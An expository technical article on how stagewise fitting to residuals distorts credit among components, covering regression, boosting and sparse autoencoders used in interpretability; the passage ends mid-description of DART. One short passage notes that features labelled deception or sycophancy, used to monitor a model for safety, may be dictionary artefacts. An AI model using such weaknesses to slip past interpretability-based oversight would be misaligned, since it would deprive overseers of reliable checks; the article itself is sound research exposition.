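# Stagewise Residual Fitting and Credit Assignment in Learned Model Decompositions

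## Additive decompositions, residuals and the question of credit

An additive decomposition describes some quantity as a sum of simpler parts plus a remainder. Statisticians write a predicted outcome as a sum of regression terms or small decision trees. Researchers who study neural networks write a network's internal states as sums of learned directions. In symbols,

$$x = g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_J(x) + e,$$

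where $x$ is the target, each $g_j$ is a component, and $e$ is whatever the components together fail to reproduce. (In regression the target is an outcome $y$ that the components predict from $x$; otherwise nothing changes.) The form is very general. Hastie (2009), in *Boosting and Additive Trees*, counts simple neural networks among its instances, along with wavelets, the short waveforms from which engineers build up signals.

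A small $e$ means that the sum approximates the target well, but it does not measure how much each component contributes. This contribution is the component's credit, and it depends partly on how the components were trained.

### Joint fitting, stagewise fitting and refitting

Joint fitting adjusts all the components at once to reduce the error of their sum. No component has a fixed target of its own during training, because the best fit for each depends on the current state of the others.

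Stagewise fitting proceeds in order. The first component trains on the target alone and then stays frozen. Subtracting its output from the target leaves the fitting residual, $r_1 = x - g_1(x)$, and the second component trains on that. After $j$ components the residual is

$$r_j = x - g_1(x) - \dots - g_j(x),$$

and it becomes the target for component $j+1$. The attraction is cost. Hastie presents the procedure as an approximation to the joint solution, useful where fitting one component is quick and fitting all of them together is not.

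The compromise is to refit the earlier components after adding a new one. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman (2001) distinguishes "stepwise" strategies, which readjust earlier terms, from "stagewise" ones, which do not. He also points out that the stagewise strategy is called matching pursuit in signal processing and boosting in machine learning.

The choice matters even when the sum is exact. Suppose the target on some input is 10 and the first component returns 12. The second component learns to return the residual, −2, making the total 10. If the first component is then refit to return 10, the residual becomes 0, leaving nothing for the second component to correct on that input.

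### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the network while it processes a text are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector they received:

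$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

Attention also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the shorthand leaves out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back.

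The word "residual" has two nearly opposite meanings. The residual stream is the running sum that a network accumulates across its layers, and its name comes from residual networks, an earlier design in which each layer computes a change to add to its input. A fitting residual is the part of a target that an approximation misses. Both meanings often come up together, because researchers often train a decomposition on the residual stream, and the fitting residual is then the part of the stream that the decomposition failed to reproduce. It helps to use "residual" alone only for the fitting residual and to call the running sum the "residual stream".

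The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer. But these components are ordinarily fitted jointly, since training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the network's final prediction error.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual coordinates of an activation are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more properties than it has dimensions. In that case, the directions for different properties overlap, and a decomposition with no more parts than dimensions cannot give each property its own part.

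A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets round this with a dictionary of directions, or atoms, usually far larger than the number of dimensions, of which only a few may be in use on any one input. It has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each atom should be present, and the decoder adds the atoms up in those amounts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

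$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. An atom $d_i$ together with its activation $z_i$ is a feature. Multiplying out the decoder gives $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. This is the additive form again, with one component per feature, a constant, and the remainder $x - \hat{x}$.

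Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the activations' sizes, pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty also shrinks activations that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with the TopK encoder, $z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity in advance, so the basic loss needs only the reconstruction term. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

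All the features of such an SAE train jointly, but some can also be fitted to a residual. In large dictionaries, many features stop activating and so stop learning. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features died in this way when nothing was done to prevent it. One of their two main remedies is an extra loss term that revives some dead features by training them to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both remedies, 7 percent of the features in the largest SAE were dead. Training on this error is not stagewise fitting in the strict sense, because the live features keep training at the same time.

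A component can also be a whole SAE. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) prove in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that adding the outputs of several SAEs is equivalent to using one larger SAE, formed by concatenating their dictionaries. In one of their two methods, each new SAE trains on the residual left by the previous ones. The question of how to assign credit is the same for an SAE in such a series as for a single feature.

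A transcoder has the same two halves and a different target. Where an SAE takes in an activation and tries to return that same activation, a transcoder takes in the input of an MLP and tries to return the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 ,$$

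where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, and they stress that the training objective is the only difference. The consequence is large all the same. An SAE describes a state of the network, while a transcoder imitates one of its computations and can stand in for the MLP when researchers trace how one feature influences another. Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea to features that write to several layers.

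### Measures of total fit

Three numbers usually accompany a trained SAE or transcoder. Explained variance measures reconstruction. Gadgil and colleagues compute it for each of the $d$ dimensions of the activation and take the average:

$$\text{EV} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{q=1}^{d}\left[1 - \frac{\sum_n \big(x_q^{(n)} - \hat{x}_q^{(n)}\big)^2}{\sum_n \big(x_q^{(n)} - \bar{x}_q\big)^2}\right],$$

where $n$ runs over the test inputs and $\bar{x}_q$ is the mean of dimension $q$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. For a transcoder the MLP's output takes the place of $x$ as the target.

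L0 is the average number of features active per input. A reconstruction that uses 30 features is easier to interpret than one that uses 3,000, so explained variance means little without the L0 at which it was reached.

Cross-entropy after replacement tests whether the reconstruction preserves what the network does. Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. Dunefsky and colleagues measure it first on the intact model and again with the transcoder in place of the MLP, and report the difference. For an SAE, the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Many papers rescale the result as "loss recovered", which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

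$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)} .$$

Here $\text{CE}(\cdot)$ is the model's cross-entropy when the vector in parentheses replaces the activation. An SAE that always returned zeros would score 0 percent, and one that reconstructed the activation perfectly would score 100 percent.

That scale makes reconstructions look better than they are, because replacing the residual stream with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature SAE scored 98.2 percent, yet Gao and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

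Explained variance can also be a poor guide to what affects a model's behavior. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary SAE had 593 features in a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's later activations and its output had two. Disturbing that direction after the first token hardly changed the output, so most of the 593 features explained variance that had little effect on what the model did.

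### Who gets the credit

Suppose two editors work in turn on a draft with 20 mistakes. The first fixes 15, misses 5, and introduces 5 new ones. The second then corrects all 10 that remain.

Five of the second editor's 10 corrections fix mistakes that were in the original draft. The other five undo changes made by the first editor, and would not have been needed if the first editor had been more careful. A reader cannot tell the two kinds apart from the final text or the number of corrections. The reader would have to look at the original draft and the first editor's version, or consider what the second editor would have done after a better first pass.

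A component trained on a residual may represent something in the target that its predecessors could not capture, or it may only offset their mistakes. A mixture of the two is also likely.

This hardly matters for prediction, which uses only the sum. It matters when someone names one component as the cause of a behavior. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they described as responding to deception, sycophancy or dangerous content. When they held some of these features at chosen values, the model's output changed in line with the descriptions. Shi and colleagues accept this as causal evidence for the particular interventions tested, but note that such tests do not establish whether the edited features are the model's own units. If one of those features arose as a correction to its neighbors, the claim "this feature caused the answer" would be partly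 about the dictionary. Someone who monitored or edited that feature for safety reasons would then be relying on a component that a better-fitted dictionary might not contain.

Even a very good total fit cannot show that credit is divided correctly among the components, because many different sets of components have the same sum. Adding any function to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the sum, the residual, the explained variance and the cross-entropy after replacement unchanged. Sparsity rules out many such swaps, since they would switch on extra features, but it sometimes favors the wrong division.

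Suppose a dictionary has one feature for "mammal" and one for "pig", both of which should be active on a text about pigs. A different dictionary can add the mammal direction to the pig feature and leave the mammal feature inactive whenever a pig appears. This fault is called feature absorption. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Shi and colleagues describe a continuous family of dictionaries from the first kind to the second, all with perfect reconstruction. Feature absorption differs from what the second editor did because no feature corrects another's error, but it shows how little the sum constrains the individual features.

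An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature per input could store a separate atom for every activation. It could then reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing anything about the network's representations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this extreme case to argue that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for a useful SAE.

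With artificial data, experimenters know the true directions, so they can measure the gap between explaining variance and recovering those directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 atoms on them. Two common SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions. TopK SAEs, however, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting.

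In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), SAEs based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to fit the residual left by earlier picks, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. The Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested portions of its dictionary to reconstruct on their own, matched the true features best despite its poor explained variance. Shi and colleagues explain that the matching-pursuit encoders exploited the overlap between true directions to improve reconstruction without recovering the directions themselves. In a language model the true directions are unknown, so evidence about credit has to come from something other than the fit.

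## What fitting to residuals does to regression coefficients

Linear regression is the simplest additive decomposition. Each component is a predictor multiplied by its slope, or coefficient, and least squares chooses the slopes that minimize the average squared residual. If we specify the rule that generates the outcome, we know the correct slopes, so with two predictors a few lines of algebra show exactly how stagewise fitting changes the credit each predictor gets.

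### Two correlated predictors

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the outcome be $y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with no noise. Fitting both predictors jointly recovers $b_1$ and $b_2$ exactly unless $|\rho| = 1$.

Stagewise fitting begins by regressing $y$ on $x_1$ alone. When a predictor has variance 1, its least-squares slope is simply its covariance with the outcome:

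$$\text{Cov}(x_1, y) = b_1 + \rho\, b_2 .$$

The extra $\rho b_2$ is the part of $x_2$'s effect that $x_1$ can reproduce, because the two move together. Subtracting the first component leaves the residual $r_1 = b_2(x_2 - \rho x_1)$. Stage two regresses that on $x_2$ and finds the slope

$$\text{Cov}(x_2, r_1) = b_2(1 - \rho^2).$$

The first slope is wrong by $\rho b_2$, and the second is too small, at $1-\rho^2$ times its true value. These errors do not cancel, so the final residual has variance $b_2^2\rho^2(1-\rho^2)$, whereas the joint fit leaves no residual.

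When $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, fitting $x_1$ first gives it a slope of 1.8, gives $x_2$ a slope of 0.36, and leaves a residual variance of 0.2304. Since $y$ has variance 3.6, the fit explains 93.6 percent of it. Fitting $x_2$ first swaps the two slopes and explains the same share of the variance. Both predictors have a coefficient of 1 in $y$, so the fivefold difference between their fitted slopes comes entirely from the order of fitting.

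Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derives these formulas for predictors of any variance and identifies the error in the first slope as omitted-variable bias. This bias occurs when a regression leaves out a relevant variable and its effect is attributed to the variables that remain.

Astronomers measure cosmic distances with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness. Some analyses first corrected each supernova's brightness for its color and the duration of its light, then regressed the residuals on the mass of its host galaxy. Duration and host mass correlate at about −0.25 to −0.37 in the five datasets that Dixon examined. In simulations built on those data, the two-step method understated the brightness difference between supernovae in heavy and light galaxies by 10 to 30 percent in four datasets and by a factor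 of two in the fifth. Fitting color, duration and host mass together recovered the true values every time.

For normally distributed variables with the correlation found in that fifth dataset, Dixon's formula gives a shortfall of only about 8 percent, far less than the factor of two. Dixon attributes the differences between formula and simulation to the shapes of the real distributions. A modest correlation is therefore weak evidence that the order of fitting did little harm.

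### A predictor that only corrects an error

In that example $x_2$ received too little credit for a real effect. It can also receive credit when it has no effect. Let $y = x_1$, and keep the correlation at 0.8. Suppose a penalty shrinks the first slope by 20 percent, from 1 to 0.8, much as a sparsity penalty shrinks the activations of an SAE. The residual is $0.2x_1$, and regressing it on $x_2$ gives a slope of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. An unpenalized joint fit gives slopes of 1 and 0.

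This is pure error absorption, yet the usual measures of fit improve. Adding $x_2$ cuts the leftover variance from 0.04 to 0.0144, so $x_2$ explains 64 percent of what stage one missed, and total explained variance rises from 96 to 98.6 percent. More data would not correct the slope, because the estimate would only converge more closely to 0.16. The slope's sign and size depend on the error in stage one. If stage one had overshot to 1.2 instead, $x_2$ would have received a slope of −0.16.

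Ordinary least squares in stage one would have prevented this, because its residuals are uncorrelated with its predictions. *Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS* (2025) points out that other methods don't guarantee this property. In the shrunken example, the residual is a small copy of $x_1$, so any later predictor correlated with $x_1$ can absorb some of it.

With three predictors, stagewise fitting can give a nonzero slope to a predictor that plays no part in $y$, even if every stage uses least squares. In the earlier example, $y = x_1 + x_2$, the two stages left the residual $-0.8x_1 + 0.64x_2$. Suppose a third predictor $x_3$ plays no part in $y$, has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$ and is uncorrelated with $x_2$. Regressing the residual on $x_3$ gives it a slope of −0.4 and cuts the residual variance from 0.2304 to 0.0704. The variance falls only because $x_3$ offsets part of the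 excess in $x_1$'s slope, which is 1.8 instead of 1. A joint fit of the three predictors gives $x_3$ a slope of zero.

### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

In the two-predictor example, stage two went wrong because it removed $x_1$ from the outcome but not from $x_2$. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, removing $x_1$ from $x_2$ as well gives the correct slope. In general, we regress a predictor on all the others and keep the residual, which is the part of it that the others do not explain. If we then regress the outcome on this residual, the slope is exactly the predictor's slope in the joint regression.

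For the second predictor this residual is $\tilde{x}_2 = x_2 - \rho x_1$, with variance $1-\rho^2$, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\tilde{x}_2, r_1)}{\text{Var}(\tilde{x}_2)} = \frac{b_2(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2} = b_2 .$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.36 divided by 0.36, or 1. Plain stagewise fitting divides the same 0.36 by the full variance of $x_2$, only 36 percent of which is independent of $x_1$.

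*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) stresses that residualizing the predictor is crucial, while residualizing the outcome $y$ is optional. The theorem therefore also repairs the example with the shrunken slope. There $\tilde{x}_2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so regressing the residual $0.2x_1$ on $\tilde{x}_2$ gives a coefficient of zero. The $0.2x_1$ that stage one missed stays visible in the residual.

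Statisticians have known the result since Yule's work of 1907, according to *The Frisch--Waugh--Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). Analysts often use it when they add terms one at a time. In time-series work, for example, *A Regression-Based Framework for the ACF, PACF, Durbin-Levinson Recursion, and One-Step-Ahead Prediction* (2026) uses it to obtain the coefficient of each additional past value from the residuals of both the outcome and the new predictor.

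Applying the theorem corrects the new slope but doesn't change the old one. If the first component stays frozen at $1.8x_1$, adding $\tilde{x}_2$ with a slope of 1 gives $1.8x_1 + (x_2 - 0.8x_1) = x_1 + x_2$. The sum is exact, but the frozen first component still contains everything the two predictors share. Wurm and Fisicaro, in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, discuss psycholinguists who replace one of two correlated predictors with its residual to remove the correlation. By the algebra above, this also moves the shared credit to the predictor they leave unchanged.

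*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cautions that a joint slope is not necessarily the effect of changing one variable while holding the rest fixed, because the theorem is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. A joint fit that omits a relevant variable has omitted-variable bias, just as stage one did. In the example where $y = x_1$, a regression on $x_2$ alone gives $x_2$ a slope of 0.8.

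Joint slopes are also noisier when predictors are correlated. With noise in the outcome, the sampling variance of each slope is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99. Two nearly identical predictors can therefore get very different joint slopes by chance, and a small dataset may not contain enough information for any method to divide the credit between them.

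### Regressing on residuals in applied research

Researchers have kept using the two-step procedure despite decades of warnings. The economist Arthur Goldberger wrote about its bias in 1961. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found a version of it, in which researchers compare groups by the residuals of an earlier regression, in 8 percent of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999 and in 2 percent of those in *Ecology*.

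Ecologists often used residuals to control for a confounding variable such as body size. Freckleton (2002) argued in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* that multiple regression already does this, estimating each effect while controlling for the others. It also avoids the bias that residual regression produces when predictors are correlated, as they generally are in ecological data.

Accounting researchers follow the same two steps when they study quantities such as "abnormal" investment, which they define as the residual from a model of normal investment. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, show that the usual procedure biases both the coefficients and their standard errors. They found significant bias in many of the four common research settings they examined, including both missed real effects and reported effects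 that did not exist. The formula $b_2(1-\rho^2)$ explains only the missed effects, because it shrinks a real effect but leaves a zero effect at zero. A false effect can arise only with a further correlated variable, like $x_3$ above, or a first stage that is not a proper least-squares fit.

### Refitting in cycles

Another repair is to go back and refit. After stage two, hold the slope of $x_2$ fixed, regress $y$ minus that component on $x_1$, and then do the same for $x_2$. If the current slopes are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, one cycle sets

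$$\beta_1 \leftarrow b_1 + \rho(b_2 - \beta_2), \qquad \beta_2 \leftarrow b_2 + \rho(b_1 - \beta_1).$$

Each update leaves one slope with an error equal to $-\rho$ times the current error in the other. A full cycle updates both slopes, so it multiplies the error in each by $\rho^2$. With $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the slopes change as follows.

| Cycle | Slope of $x_1$ | Slope of $x_2$ | Leftover variance | Explained variance |
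|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain stagewise) | 1.800 | 0.360 | 0.2304 | 93.6% |
| 2 | 1.512 | 0.590 | 0.0944 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 1.328 | 0.738 | 0.0387 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 1.210 | 0.832 | 0.0158 | 99.6% |
| Limit (joint fit) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The fit improves faster than the slopes do. After four cycles the sum explains 99.6 percent of the variance, but the first slope is still 45 percent larger than the second. The slope errors fall below a hundredth of their initial size after 11 cycles, but this takes 230 cycles when the correlation is 0.99.

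Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2015), in *A New Perspective on Boosting in Linear Regression via Subgradient Optimization*, prove a general version for any number of predictors. Their procedure repeatedly picks the predictor that best fits the current residual, regresses the residual on it, and adds the result to that predictor's slope. The predictions converge to those of the joint least-squares fit, with an error that shrinks geometrically. With two predictors this is the same as cycling, because a predictor that has just been fitted can't explain any more of the residual, so the next pick must be the other one. They caution that with noisy data, stopping before convergence often predicts new data better. Someone who tunes only for prediction may therefore stop while the slopes, and the credit based on them, still depend on the order of fitting.

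Refitting also distinguishes a second component that has a real effect from one that only fits what the first component missed. When $y = x_1$ and the first slope starts at 0.8, ordinary refits reduce $x_2$'s slope from 0.16 to 0.102, then to 0.066, and on toward zero. In the example where $x_2$ has a real effect, its slope grows toward 1.

This works only if the refit removes the original flaw. If the penalty shrinks $x_1$'s slope by 20 percent at every refit but does not shrink $x_2$'s slope, the slopes settle at about 0.59 for $x_1$ and 0.33 for $x_2$. The irrelevant predictor, $x_2$, ends up with twice the slope it had before any refitting, because the more of the outcome it fits, the less remains for the next refit of $x_1$.

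None of this arises when the predictors are orthogonal, which for variables with mean zero means uncorrelated. Setting $\rho = 0$ in the formulas gives slopes of $b_1$ and $b_2$ in either order, and one pass reaches the joint fit. Even a badly shrunken first slope doesn't affect the second, because $x_2$ is orthogonal to the part of $x_1$ left in the residual. With more than two predictors, every pair must be orthogonal to guarantee that order doesn't matter. An SAE has more atoms than dimensions, so its atoms cannot all be orthogonal to each other.

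### Many small steps

Forward stagewise regression takes very small steps so that no predictor gets a large slope early. All slopes start at zero. At each step the algorithm finds the predictor most correlated with the current residual, moves that predictor's slope by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the correlation, and updates the residual. It may choose the same predictor thousands of times, so despite the method's name, a slope is not frozen after its first update. The similarly named forward stepwise regression adds one predictor at a time and refits all the chosen predictors jointly after each addition, as orthogonal matching pursuit does in signal processing.

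Taking small steps changes the result in both examples. When $y = x_1 + x_2$, the predictors are equally correlated with the outcome, so the algorithm alternates between them and their slopes rise together. By the time the leftover variance has fallen to 0.2304, both slopes are about 0.75, compared with 1.8 and 0.36 under plain stagewise fitting. When $y = x_1$, the residual at a slope of 0.8 is still more correlated with $x_1$ than with $x_2$, so the next step goes to $x_1$ again and the slope on $x_2$ stays at zero. In the earlier example, $x_2$ received a nonzero slope because the procedure froze the slope on $x_1$ at 0.8 and then fitted $x_2$ to the residual.

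*Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) connected this procedure to the lasso, a form of joint fitting that minimizes the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute slopes within a chosen limit. The limit works like the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss. In the example where $y = x_1$, a limit of 0.8 gives $x_1$ a slope of 0.8 and $x_2$ a slope of 0. The first slope is as shrunken as before, but $x_2$ absorbs nothing, because explaining the same variance with $x_2$ would use up more of the limit than explaining it with $x_1$.

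Efron and colleagues ran the lasso and forward stagewise regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, predicting the progress of the disease from ten measurements. Forward stagewise regression took 6,000 steps, and its slopes followed almost the same paths as the lasso's as they grew. The paths are similar because simple modifications of a third algorithm, least angle regression, produce both the lasso and forward stagewise regression with infinitely small steps. Least angle regression starts with the predictor most correlated with the outcome and raises its slope until a second predictor is equally correlated with the residual. It then moves both slopes, keeping the two correlations equal, until a third predictor has the same correlation, and continues in this way with the remaining predictors. It took ten steps on the diabetes data. All three methods end at the joint least-squares fit.

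They can differ along the way. The lasso may reduce a slope that it raised earlier. Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007) show in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* that forward stagewise regression solves a version of the lasso in which slopes may not turn back toward zero. More exactly, each predictor also has a negative copy, and neither copy's slope may fall. Credit given early is therefore harder to withdraw in forward stagewise regression, even with tiny steps. The three methods follow the same path when the predictors are orthogonal, and for certain other sets of predictors.

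Hastie and colleagues also compared the lasso and stagewise fitting on strongly correlated predictors. They simulated 60 observations of 1,000 predictors, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.95 within each group. Only one predictor per group had a true effect. The lasso's slopes fluctuated widely in the later stages, while the stagewise slopes rose smoothly. The two methods still reached about the same minimum error on new data, so prediction error could not be used to choose between their quite different accounts of which predictors mattered.

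In this setting, the analyst chooses all the predictors before fitting. Boosting builds each new predictor during training, as *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes, so the residual influences the predictor itself as well as its coefficient.

### Dividing the explained variance

Credit can be measured by a predictor's slope or by the amount of variance it explains. *Multiple regression and inference in ecology and conservation biology* (Mac Nally, 2002) treats isolating the variance each predictor explains as a different task from finding the best predictive model. These amounts depend on the order in which predictors enter the model, even when every fit is joint.

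Sequential sums of squares add predictors one at a time, refit jointly after each addition, and credit the newcomer with the increase in explained variance. In the example with $y = x_1 + x_2$ and $\rho = 0.8$, $x_1$ explains 3.24 of the total 3.6 if it enters first, and $x_2$ then adds 0.36. Entering second, $x_1$ adds only 0.36. (Plain stagewise fitting, without the refit, would credit the second predictor with just 0.13.)

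Marginal sums of squares credit each predictor with what it adds when fitted last. Each gets 0.36, which leaves 2.88 of the 3.6 unassigned. The marginal amounts can also add up to more than the total. If $y = x_1 - x_2$, the variance of $y$ is 0.4, and each predictor explains only 0.04 on its own but adds 0.36 when fitted last, so the later predictor gets most of the credit.

Freckleton accepts the sequential version when there are reasons to estimate effects in a hierarchical order. For example, one might enter age before diet because diet cannot change a person's age. An SAE's features have no such order.

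Shapley averaging, which takes its name from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, removes the choice of order by averaging over all of them. If $V(S)$ is the variance that a set $S$ of predictors explains, the credit of predictor $j$ among $p$ predictors is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[V(\text{predictors before } j,\ \text{and } j) - V(\text{predictors before } j)\big].$$

In the example with $y = x_1 + x_2$, each predictor gets $(3.24 + 0.36)/2 = 1.8$. The credits add up to the total, and interchangeable predictors receive equal amounts. Thirty predictors already have about a billion subsets to evaluate, so larger problems require sampling the orders.

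Averaging over entry orders can give credit to a predictor that is only correlated with one that matters. When $y = x_1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the irrelevant $x_2$ explains 0.64 of the variance in $y$ if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. Its Shapley credit is therefore 0.32, although its slope in the joint regression is zero. Credits also depend on which other predictors are included. If an exact copy of $x_1$ is added, $x_1$ and the copy share credit equally, even though $y$ has not changed.

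Averaging over frozen components also leaves their training errors in place. The example of pure error absorption had components $0.8x_1$ and $0.16x_2$. Let $V(S)$ be the reduction in squared error when only the components in $S$ are switched on. The second component's Shapley credit is then 0.128, or 13 percent of the total, even though a correct first stage would have left it nothing to fit. This is more than the 0.0256 it adds in its actual place in the sequence, because half the weight in the average goes to the order in which it is added before $0.8x_1$.

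## Boosting: what later learners contribute

Boosting trains its components one at a time, each on the residual of the sum of the earlier ones. Each component is usually a small decision tree, which uses yes-or-no questions about the inputs to sort examples into groups called leaves and predicts one number for each leaf. A tree with a single question is called a stump.

### The gradient boosting algorithm

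Friedman's version works with almost any loss $L(y, F)$, or measure of error. It starts from the best constant prediction $F_0$, which is the mean outcome for squared error. Round $m$ then has four steps.

1. For each training example, compute $r_i = -\partial L(y_i, F)/\partial F$ at the current prediction. This negative gradient is the direction in which the prediction should move to reduce the loss.
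2. Fit a tree $h_m$ to the values $r_i$ by least squares.
3. Find the multiplier $\rho_m$ that gives $F_{m-1} + \rho_m h_m$ the lowest loss.
4. Set $F_m = F_{m-1} + \nu\,\rho_m h_m$, where the learning rate $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1.

For the loss $(y-F)^2/2$, the negative gradient is $y - F$, the ordinary residual. For absolute error, it is only the residual's sign, so an extreme outlier has no more influence on the next tree than any other example.

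With a learning rate $\nu$ below 1, boosting shrinks each tree's predictions before adding them to the model. Friedman tested this on 5,000 noisy observations of a random function with ten inputs. Without shrinkage, the best model had 15 trees and an error 0.48 times that of a constant prediction. With $\nu = 0.125$, the best model had 146 trees and a relative error of 0.32. Lowering $\nu$ to 0.03 increased the number of trees to 855 without reducing the error further. Shrinking a finished model barely helped. The benefit therefore comes from changing what the later trees fit, though in 2001 Friedman called the reason a mystery.

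### Why the sum improves and the parts need not mean anything

A small tree is too simple to fit most targets, so it makes systematic errors, called bias. If a learner recovers 30 percent of some pattern in whatever data it receives, 70 percent of the pattern remains in the residual after one round, 49 percent after two, and less than 3 percent after ten. *Boosting Algorithms* (Bühlmann and Hothorn, 2008) recommends learners with low variance, meaning that they change little from one sample to another, even if their bias is high, because more rounds can reduce the bias.

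The rounds also fit noise. For kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted average of nearby outcomes, *L2 boosting in kernel regression* (2009) proves that each round improves the rate at which bias vanishes without worsening the rate for variance. The variance itself still grows. According to *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008), it eventually rises by more than the bias falls, so boosting has to stop before then. Bias reduction also doesn't explain every success of boosting. A *Comment* (2008) on Bühlmann and Hothorn's article notes that Leo Breiman got good results from boosting large, high-variance trees, and that this case still lacked a theory.

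Each tree after the first estimates the error of the sum of the trees before it, so its shape may not match anything in the target. Let $y = x$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and boost stumps without shrinkage. The first stump splits at 0.5 and predicts 0.25 below and 0.75 above. Its residual is a sawtooth that climbs from −0.25 to 0.25 twice. The best second stump splits at about 0.19 (or, equally well, at 0.81), subtracting 0.15 below the split and adding 0.04 above it, although the line $y = x$ has no break or bend at 0.19. The second stump also raises every prediction in the upper half, where the first stump had the average exactly right, and a later stump has to undo that. The sum still approaches a straight line. The same procedure applies when each learner is a whole SAE, where the meaning of each part matters much more.

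### Over-specialization and dropout

Late trees often affect only a few examples. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015), in *DART*, call this over-specialization. When they trained boosted trees to locate 53,500 CT images along the body's axis, most examples in the later trees landed in leaves that predicted close to zero. Friedman describes a related effect in classification, where one can often drop 90 to 95 percent of the examples from a round without losing accuracy, because the model already classifies them confidently.

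Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach also measured each tree's average prediction over the training data. The 100th tree's average was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first tree's without shrinkage, and about 4 orders smaller with a learning rate of 0.1. These differences mostly follow from arithmetic. A least-squares tree leaves residuals that average zero, so without shrinkage every later tree's predictions must also average zero, apart from rounding error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average residual falls by a tenth each round, so the 100th tree is fitted to residuals whose average is $0.9^{99}$, or about 0.00003, of its initial value. Positive and negative predictions also cancel in an average. When they averaged the absolute predictions instead, the first tree's average was still orders of magnitude larger than the rest, partly because their version has no starting constant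 and the first tree must supply the mean.

Their remedy borrows dropout from neural networks, where it means switching off random connections during training. DART switches off whole trees. In each round it

- drops a random set of $k$ existing trees, always at least one;
- fits a new tree to the residual of the trees that remain;
- multiplies the new tree by $1/(k+1)$ and the dropped trees by $k/(k+1)$, then puts them all back.

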